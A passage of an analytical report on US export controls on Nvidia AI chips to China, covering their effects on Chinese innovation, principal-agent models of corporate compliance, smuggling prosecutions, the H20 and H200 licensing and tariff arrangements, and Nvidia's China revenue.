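| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | +361% |

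The firms did more research rather than simply buying the same goods from Europe or Japan. Their Chinese suppliers also did more research, and the response was clearest among privately owned firms. This is what we would expect if Nvidia's argument is right.

The 361% increase is from a very low base, about 0.02 patent applications per supplier a year, to about 0.09. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, the earliest available, and assume that the same relationships existed years before. When they matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increases in patents and inventors were still statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending was not.

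The two groups of products also differ because officials chose which to control partly by their military usefulness. Beijing may have promoted research on militarily useful goods in those years for reasons unrelated to the American rule. If it did, the comparison would attribute some of the effect of Chinese policy to the American rule.

Other research also supports the premise that denying technology to a rival stimulates its research and moves orders to its domestic firms. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the restricted lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. CEPA describes research that found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

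The target may do more research without getting better technology, though, because it also loses imports that it could learn from. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) models both effects. There, an American export restriction encourages Chinese firms to do research by reducing the competition they face at home. It also reduces the knowledge that reaches China through trade, and it shrinks the market for American firms, which then do less research.

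Ma and colleagues modeled the controls as a 30% export tax on American dual-use goods. Chinese research rose in most of the affected industries, but Chinese technology generally got worse because the loss of knowledge outweighed the added research. In computers and electronics, the category closest to chips, China's research fell by 1.2% and its level of technology by 2.2%. American research in that industry fell by 1.1%. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

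These results depend on how much knowledge travels with goods. Ma and colleagues used patent citations to estimate that 10% more trade brings roughly 3% more knowledge. When they remove this channel from a simplified version of the model, the controls improve the target's technology. Since buying an Nvidia chip doesn't teach a company to make one, AI chips may be closer to this simplified case than to the average electronic product. That would make s larger than the full model implies.

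However, making advanced chips takes manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) as well as research, and the United States and its allies also restrict China's access to that equipment and memory. In December 2025, Hiscott cited an estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese customers wanted. Analysts expected its output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more memory. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched the H200's performance until late 2027 at the earliest.

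A shortage at Huawei also weakens the warning that a ban would give it a protected market. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take few customers from it, and a ban would add little to its revenue. A ban could still matter by convincing Huawei and its investors that demand will last long enough to justify new factories. The evidence from 2007 doesn't show how large that effect would be, because few of the firms it covers faced such severe limits on what they could build.

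Ma and colleagues also calculated which trade policy would be best for the United States. If Washington cared only about American income, it would subsidise exports of computers and electronics to China by 65.4%, because the larger market would encourage so much American research. American income would rise by 3.95% and Chinese income by 6.49%. But if Washington also gave Chinese income a negative weight, one tenth the size of the weight on American income, the best policy for the same industry became a 500% export tax, the highest the model allowed.

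In another version, the government could also subsidise production at home. The subsidy for exporting computers and electronics to China then almost disappeared, and American income rose by 11.58%. So even where research at home is very valuable, selling to the rival may be a poor way to fund it. A government could instead support the research directly, for example with tax credits for firms that lose sales.

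### Dependence and leverage

Washington has more leverage the harder it is for Chinese developers to move their software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, argues that export controls give up this leverage. In *Back & Forth 5*, he calls them "a self-inflicted wound" because they make China more independent of the American economy.

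Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply in the same exchange that China wanted self-sufficiency before the current controls existed. They think the right question is whether China would have advanced faster or slower without the controls. The dates support their first point. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* quotes a 2015 Chinese plan to replace imports in key industries by 2025. The United States did not restrict chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE until April 2018.

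But a government can have a plan for years without pursuing it urgently, and its companies may ignore it while better foreign products are available. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that fear of losing supplies, along with public investment and government purchasing rules, is making Chinese companies switch to domestic suppliers faster. The controls could therefore have sped up the drive for self-sufficiency even if they did not start it.

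A rival that sees the danger of dependence can also limit it. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours controls, predicts that China would stockpile American chips, learn what it could from them and keep building its own. The Chinese state has already issued guidance warning companies against relying on Nvidia. If the Chinese industry would grow equally fast with or without Nvidia's sales there, s would be zero, and the home state in the example would want only 10 chips sold.

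Another weakness of leverage is that it works only if the home state might really stop the sales, and the more believable that threat is, the more reason the rival has to find a substitute. Washington can use it at full strength only once, because China will then prepare for the next time.

Some officials hope for a broader dependence, in which customers who buy American chips go on to use American models. Hiscott objects that AI chips run any company's models. In one count, developers had trained 100 of 103 Chinese models on American hardware, and those models still competed with American ones. Some officials' comparison with Huawei's 5G networks fails for the same reason, since a country that buys Huawei's equipment has to use its software too.

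None of these studies measures whether dependence on American chips has changed what the Chinese government does. Leverage has less evidence behind it than the other benefits that supporters claim for selling.

### How much the computing power is worth

The prices that Chinese buyers pay are evidence against the remaining premise, that k is small compared with r and s. Girishankar and Borman report that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips. They would not pay double for something that made little difference to them, although a chip's worth to a company may be more or less than the harm it does to American security.

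Smuggling also makes it harder to say what a legal sale adds. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If a legal chip replaces a smuggled one, the rival gains only the money it saves, and both k and s are smaller than they would be under a ban that worked.

Estimates of k, like those of D, often come from companies with something to gain. Huang's company earns money from the sales. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers.

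The claim that American chips will make China dependent is also in tension with the claim that the chips' computing power matters little. Chinese companies would come to depend on Nvidia because its chips let them do things that Huawei's don't, and those same abilities make k large. A better chip therefore tends to raise both k and s.

Lutnick's idea of selling China only weaker chips is meant to win customers from Huawei while limiting the harm to the United States. In principle, Washington could approve a chip just good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's. Each one that replaced a Huawei chip would do little extra harm because it would be only slightly better. But while Huawei can't make enough chips, most American ones would add to China's total computing power instead of replacing Huawei's. Once Huawei can make enough, Washington would have to approve a better chip each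 time Huawei improved its own.

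## Governments as principals and firms as agents

A ban, a levy or a limit on chip quality works only if companies apply it to their own customers. Nvidia and the manufacturers that build servers around its chips take the orders and arrange delivery. US officials see little of this and rely on the companies for much of what they know. Economists study such relationships with *principal-agent theory*, in which a *principal* needs something done by an *agent* that has its own aims and better information. Here the home state is the principal and the firm is the agent.

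### How the model works

In the standard model, events happen in this order:

1. The principal sets the terms, such as a payment, a rule or a fine.
2. The agent accepts them or walks away.
3. An agent that accepts decides how much effort to make, and the principal can't observe this.
4. The principal sees a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and pays or punishes the agent according to the terms.

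The terms between a chip firm and its government would hardly matter if both wanted the same thing. They often want different things, but if officials knew everything the firm knows, they could order it to refuse the harmful sales.

Some of what governments don't know about firms is *hidden information*, which the agent has before the principal sets the terms. A chip firm knows better than officials how much research it would cancel if it lost its Chinese customers, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Governments also face *hidden action*, conduct that the principal can't observe, such as how carefully the firm checks who its customers are.

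Workable terms have to meet two conditions. Under the *participation constraint*, the agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting as it would with its best alternative:

E[u(a\*)] ≥ u₀

Under the *incentive constraint*, the agent must expect to do at least as well by taking the action the principal wants, a\*, as by taking any other action a:

E[u(a\*)] ≥ E[u(a)]

Here u is the agent's payoff after any reward or fine, E is the average over good and bad luck, and u₀ is the value of the alternative. The two constraints can conflict. A heavier fine gives a firm more reason to be careful, but even a careful firm can be unlucky, and the firm will give up the business if the fine is heavy enough.

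### Where the model fits badly

Nvidia's managers answer to shareholders, and the government adds conditions to a business that exists for other reasons. The government didn't hire Nvidia and can't replace it with a more obedient supplier, as an employer might replace a sales manager. Nvidia can't decline American law while it operates in the United States, so its alternative u₀ is to leave a market, move work abroad or redesign a product so that a rule no longer covers it.

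Firms can also lobby to change the terms, whereas in the textbook model only the principal sets them. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, report that President Trump began his second term with new chip controls and reversed course after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla went with him. A firm facing a costly rule can therefore comply or lobby to change it, and lobbying may cost less.

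### Norris's five conditions

The political scientist William Norris adapted the model to governments and companies. Norris (2016), in *Chinese Economic Statecraft*, asks when a state can get commercial firms to serve its foreign policy. He names five conditions:

- Market structure. A government can watch a few firms more easily than hundreds, but one or two giants may be strong enough to resist it. Control should be easiest with a handful of competitors.
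- State unity. When agencies or factions disagree, firms can play them off against each other.
- Compatible goals. A firm needs little supervision if the profitable choice is also the one the state wants.
- Reporting relationship. A state has more control over a firm that it owns or finances, or whose managers it appoints.
- Balance of resources. The side with more money, staff and expertise has the advantage.

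In a review of the book, Zhang describes market structure and state unity as the primary factors and the other three as affecting how strongly those two work. Zhang also points out that governments can reshape markets, for example by creating a few large state companies, so market structure may be a result of state control as well as a cause.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Krapels, reviewing *Chinese Economic Statecraft*, objects that many of the cases are old and that Norris codes control as either present or absent, although Norris accepts that it varies by degree. Verma (2016), in *Book Review*, finds only circumstantial evidence of state control in the case of a Chinese oil company in Sudan. The five conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting how much control a government will have.

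### American leverage in 1960 and today

The balance of resources between governments and firms has changed most. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that American export controls were stable for much of the Cold War because leading technology firms depended on federal money.

| | Cold War | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of American R&D spending | 65% (1960) | 19% (2024) |
| Business share of American R&D spending | 33% (1960) | 75% (2024) |
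| Government as a customer | NASA and the Defense Department bought all semiconductors in the first four years of production | Less than 1% of sales at Micron, Alphabet, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Meta |

Nvidia reports no revenue as a prime federal contractor, though it may have classified contracts. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. In 2025, companies based in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales. A firm in that position loses far more by giving up China than by displeasing federal buyers.

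Even in the 1940s and 1950s, officials worried about keeping industry's support while they restricted trade, according to Phenomenal World (2023). But their job was easier because American firms had few sales to the Soviet Union or China to lose. Federal funding and the small size of these markets both favoured stable controls, and Bloomfield and Gordon's comparison can't show how much each contributed. If the small markets mattered most, restoring federal funding would secure less cooperation than the Cold War record suggests.

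Market structure also makes it hard for Washington to police the chip supply chain. Nvidia, at the top, is so important to American AI that officials can't easily punish it. Further down, its chips pass through so many server makers, resellers and data centres that these firms are hard to watch.

The state is also divided. Esposito and Sergi describe a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on *remote access*, the use of chips in another country over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so the Bureau, which runs the licensing system, was apparently not in charge of a major change to it.

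Nvidia does not report to the government, because private shareholders own it and its board picks the chief executive. The government deals with the company mainly as a regulator. Both want American leadership in AI, but their goals conflict over sales to China. Of the five conditions, only this partial overlap in goals gives Washington much help as a principal.

### A worked example: when screening pays

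The following numbers are an illustration. An order earns the firm a margin of 40, and there is a 30% chance that the chips will end up with a banned buyer, which officials call *diversion*. The firm can screen the customer for 2. Screening always reveals a planned diversion, and the firm then cancels the order and loses the margin. The expected cost of screening is

2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14

On average, the firm earns 26 per order if it screens and 40 if it doesn't. Only 2 of the 14 difference is the cost of checking. The other 12 is lost business, so cheaper checks would barely change the firm's decision.

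Now suppose that the government detects 10% of diversions and fines the firm F each time. An unscreened order leads to a fine with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the firm screens only if

0.03F > 14

The fine has to exceed about 467, nearly 12 times the margin on the order. More generally, if m is the margin, c the cost of screening, r the chance of diversion and δ the chance of detection, the condition is

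F > (m + c/r)/δ

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Multiple of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,333 | 58 |
| 10% | 467 | 12 |
| 25% | 187 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 93 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 47 | 1.2 |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 capped civil fines at the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If the order in the example sells for 60, a fine of twice its value would be 120, which would be enough only if the government detected at least 39% of diversions. Criminal charges and a ban on exporting can raise the total penalty well beyond this cap.

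In practice, screening misses some planned diversions. If it catches only 80% of them, a careful firm that receives 100 orders cancels 24 and fills 76, and 6 of those still reach a banned buyer. The fine now has to exceed about 483 to make screening worthwhile, which is the incentive constraint. The participation constraint limits the fine to about 4,730, because above that even a careful firm would expect to lose money and would stop taking such orders, including the 70 from honest customers.

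These errors also make it hard to tell a careful firm from a careless one. About 8% of the careful firm's filled orders are diverted, compared with 30% of the careless firm's, so one diverted order is weak evidence of carelessness. The share diverted over hundreds of orders would be good evidence, but officials would need to know where the chips went.

If the law punished only firms that knew about a diversion, a firm could avoid any fine by not asking questions. American export rules partly close this gap by treating awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, and by letting officials infer that awareness when a firm deliberately avoids the facts. The new remote-access rule also depends on what the seller knows, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's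 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Officials can therefore punish poor screening even if they never find a diverted chip.

### What the smuggling cases show

Most of the public detail about chip smuggling comes from criminal charges, many of which the courts have yet to test. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China over almost three years (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) values the servers in that case at $2.5 billion or more. In October, the Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology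 company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven defendants in cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Two have pleaded guilty. The $974 million total is hard to reconcile with Choudhury's figure for a single case, so the two reports probably count different things.

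The totals still allow a rough check on the 10% detection rate in the example. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts. $974 million would then buy servers drawing about 32 megawatts, or around 2% of the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues estimate have ended up in China. Adding the whole $2.5 billion, which may overlap with the first figure, raises the share to about 8%. Cases still under investigation would raise it further, but on this evidence 10% is not too pessimistic an assumption.

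Nvidia's expected fine depends on the chance that Nvidia itself will have to pay. The company is not a defendant in any of these cases, so its expected fine has so far been close to zero. Diversion has harmed Nvidia in other ways, by bringing hostile hearings and contributing to stricter rules.

Hidden action can also occur inside a firm. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of AI servers to Chinese customers. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure in a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If the charge is true, Nvidia's head office had the same problem with its manager that the US government has with Nvidia. A fine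 on the company would then work only if the company could supervise its staff.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That could be true even if many chips reached China, because it concerns only what Nvidia believed about its customers.

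Nvidia said after the hearing that Huang had made clear its compliance with export control laws. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. A firm can obey the law and still screen less than its government would like if the law leaves it some choice about how thoroughly to screen. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

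Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to it, including some that Nvidia had learned about from recent press reports. He had not volunteered to Nvidia's board his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, so the directors could not weigh that conflict of interest when they judged Megaspeed. Huang said that he gave the executive no confidential information.

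Officials may have known more about Megaspeed than Nvidia did. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the department told Nvidia. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats want records of the government's own investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it. The textbook principal-agent model assumes that the agent is better informed, but an intelligence service may know things about a foreign buyer that no compliance department could find out. If officials don't share such warnings with the firm, a larger fine can't make it act on them.

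Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Outsiders can see these changes but not how many doubtful orders the company now turns down.

Remote access is a different problem because much of it broke no rule, and fines do not deter sales that the terms allow. Bloomfield and Gordon write that Chinese companies lawfully used advanced chips through the cloud, and Morrison Foerster calls the Commerce Department's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, and also covers data centres that later change customers. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*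 (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Compliance now depends on knowing who rents the chips, and Huang told senators that those users are not Nvidia's customers.

### Licences, fines and location checks

Licensing takes effect before the chips leave the country, when a refusal can still prevent the harm. But officials rely heavily on what the applicant tells them, and BIS has few people to check it. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, but exempts sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports them. The exemption lets officials spend less time on buyers that American law can reach more directly.

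Licensing also lets a government threaten a firm with the loss of future orders. In the example, a careful firm earns 26 per order, so the threat of losing 18 orders has about the same effect as a fine of 467. The threat is less believable against Nvidia than against a small exporter, because cutting off Nvidia's exports would badly damage an industry that the government wants to protect.

Nvidia could pay a very large fine, but a small reseller can go bankrupt, so raising the fine beyond what it can pay has no extra effect. This is an argument for making large suppliers responsible for checking resellers, although a supplier several transactions away from the final buyer may have little chance of spotting a diversion. Prison sentences can deter people whose reselling companies have no assets to lose.

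Location checks can raise δ, the chance of detection. In the example, raising it from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary fine from 467 to 93. Nvidia has introduced software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says can help verify where chips are. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Nvidia's fleet-management service is optional and that the operator can disable or remove it. Smugglers have much more reason to do this than honest operators do.

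One proposal would put a 5G radio and a security circuit inside the chip's package. A verifier would send the chip a message and time the reply, since a signal from farther away takes longer to arrive. A chip that failed the check would stop computing until it passed again. In simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, whereas ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 kilometres. Nobody has built the system, though, and each approved site would need its own private 5G cell. The system would not cover chips already sold, and it would not stop remote access, because a chip in an approved data centre passes the test no matter who is renting it.

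### Purchases, equity stakes and tax credits

The government could instead make firms depend on it more by becoming a major customer that could threaten to take its business elsewhere. But a buyer that provides less than 1% of a company's sales can't make up for the loss of a market that provides 20%, and buying enough chips to change this would be expensive. Purchases give the government more leverage over young companies, as they did when it was the only customer for semiconductors.

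An equity stake makes a firm report more closely to the government, especially if it comes with board seats or a right to information, but many stakes come with neither. When the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel in August 2025, Intel said the ownership would be passive, with no seat on its board. Even state ownership doesn't guarantee control. The Cato Institute, summarising Norris's work, notes that Chinese local and national officials can be hard to bring into line, which makes it harder to use state-owned companies strategically. A stake also gives the Treasury a share of the profits from sales to a rival state, which gives the government another reason to allow those sales.

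Bloomfield and Gordon propose stricter export controls together with tax credits for the industries they hurt. Firms that expected compensation for lost sales would have less reason to lobby against the controls, and the credits would replace some of the lost incentive to do research. Controls might then last long enough to work. They argue that policy currently alternates between strict and loose. China stocks up during the loose periods, while American firms never know how large their market will be.

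One objection to compensating firms is that they lose little during a chip shortage, because other customers buy whatever China can't. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that this may hold in the short run but reply that firms plan research around the size of their market over many years. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the CSIS study found no sign that controls had reduced R&D. A government paying compensation would have to estimate how much more the firms would have spent on R&D with full access to China, and the firms would have good reason to overstate the amount.

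Another objection is that taxpayers would be paying some of the world's richest companies to obey the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this has some force, but they answer that controls exist to protect America's technological lead, so controls that weaken research at home defeat their own purpose. They add that the government can design credits to reward additional research rather than profit in general. With such credits, the government would also not have to calculate each firm's lost Chinese sales, though some of the money would still go to research that firms would have done anyway.

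Tax credits alone also do not address hidden action. In the screening example, a credit of 14 per order would fully compensate a careful firm. But a careless firm that received the same credit would earn 54 per order, compared with 40 for the careful firm, so skipping the checks would still earn an extra 14. Congress could make firms forfeit their credits if investigators find they failed to screen. Losing the credit would then work like a fine, and the firm's incentive to screen would again depend on how often investigators detect failures.

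## Nvidia's sales to China and the lobbying over export controls

The US government changed its rules for Nvidia's sales to China six times between October 2022 and November 2026. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing chips that fell just below them. Later it lobbied the president directly, and in December 2025 he agreed to let it sell China a chip with nearly seven times the computing power of the one his officials had blocked in April.

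### Chips that fell just below the limits

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing speed of 4,800 on the measure officials now call *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

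Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds in the October 2022 US export controls, one for computing speed and one for the rate of data exchange between chips. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100 to create the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

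| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Worldwide |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | China |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Worldwide |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | China |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | China |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Worldwide |

Officials closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. They also added a test of *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies getting around the limit with many small chips. Weaker chips came under the rule if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

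Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both sets of limits. Its computing speed was 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster. A chip running a finished model must read the model's parameters from memory for each piece of text it produces, so memory speed often matters more than computing speed for this work. The H20 became more useful as developers turned to models that write out long chains of reasoning.

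Nvidia broke no rule by redesigning its chips around the export limits. A firm can design to any fixed threshold and keep every feature that officials don't measure. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not control the H20 until April 2025.

### The H20 restriction and the 15% deal

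In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.

Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself about three months later. It granted licences in August. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue and that they had settled on 15%.

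This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it.

The sums turned out to be very small. The August licences brought Nvidia about $60 million in H20 sales, 15% of which is $9 million. Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

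### The H200 and the 25% tariff

After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

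The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits sit just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule gives as an example, and they exclude Blackwell. An applicant also has to certify that:

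- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer
- making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own users, including those who connect remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

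Approval is still not automatic, and the department kept its presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' sites in most other countries.

The 50% cap is a kind of quota, but it depends on American purchases, not on the harm the chips might do. In the earlier worked example, the best quota for the home state was 15 chips and the firm wanted to sell 40. If American customers had bought 100 chips, the cap would be 50, so it would have no effect. The cap also applies to each product separately, so once American customers switch to newer chips, the cap on the H200 stops rising while America's total computing power continues to grow.

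The government collects its 25% through a tariff on imports, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. It works like this:

1. A manufacturer in Asia makes the chips.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States, because its licence requires an inspection there.
3. Customs charges a duty of 25% of their value.
4. Nvidia sends the chips on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the president's proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), rules this out.

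In the proclamation, Trump justified the tariff as a way to reduce American dependence on imported chips, but he exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and public agencies. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* points out that this leaves mostly chips that nobody intends to use in the United States. With those exemptions, the tariff can do little to encourage American manufacturing and mainly raises money from re-exports.

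The duty may also bring in less than 25% of what Chinese customers pay, because it depends on the value Nvidia declares when the chips enter the country. In the worked example, a chip costs 20 to make. If customs charged the duty on 20 instead of the final price, the firm would pay 5 per chip and sell 37.5 chips. The Treasury would collect about 188, compared with 581 from a 25% share of revenue.

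### Sales in 2026

Nvidia received a licence in February 2026 to ship small quantities of H200s to named Chinese customers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that exports had been minimal so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, and the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

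Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per H200, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia's forecast included no such sales.

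The forecast alone would not prove that the business had ended, because Nvidia had also forecast no Chinese revenue from data-centre computing chips for the October quarter and then sold the $2.4 billion. But in November Kress said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), which adds that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

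Her announcement came a day after the Commerce Department's rule on remote access, which may cost Nvidia far more than the end of H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while H200 sales at the October quarter's rate would bring in less than $10 billion a year. Kress replied that unfilled orders for newer chips would protect total revenue.

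Huang had resigned the week before the rule came out, and Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive later in November. At the start of December 2026, licensing policy allowed H200 sales, but Nvidia expected no revenue from them.

### What China has been worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's annual reports break out revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in two ways. The older reports use the customer's billing address. *Segment Information*, from the latest annual report, uses the location of the customer's headquarters and restates two earlier years on that basis. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January.

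| Financial year | China revenue by billing address | Share of total | China revenue by headquarters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | n/a | n/a |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | n/a | n/a |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | n/a | n/a | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from China fell in the year of the first controls, but demand for gaming chips also slumped that year. Revenue from China then grew for two years as the rules tightened, and it doubled between 2024 and 2025 when measured by customers' headquarters. The chips that Nvidia designed for China protected its sales there. In the year that one of them, the H20, was restricted, revenue from China fell by 21%, while the company's total revenue rose by 65%.

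Most of the 2026 figure came from business outside the licences. The H20 accounted for about $4.7 billion, counting sales before the restriction and those under the August licences. The other $15 billion must have come from different products, such as gaming and networking equipment, or from chips that Chinese companies installed in other countries. Nvidia does not publish the split, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this revenue the remote-access rule threatens.

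Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the October 2026 quarter, and about 2% of it came from licensed sales to China. Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. That equals almost 40% of the company's revenue in financial year 2025, but only about a tenth of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia still has reason to lobby for access, but it needs the Chinese market much less than it did when the controls began.

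### Lobbying and meetings with the president

In its required disclosures, Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025. These are small sums for a company of its size. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024.

These records omit much of Nvidia's influence. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can meet the president repeatedly without registering. Huang met Trump shortly before each of the main decisions of 2025.

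| Huang's meeting with Trump | What the government did next |
|---|---|
| Early April: dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Told Nvidia within days that the H20 needed a licence |
| 10 July: White House | Assured Nvidia by 14 July that it would grant H20 licences |
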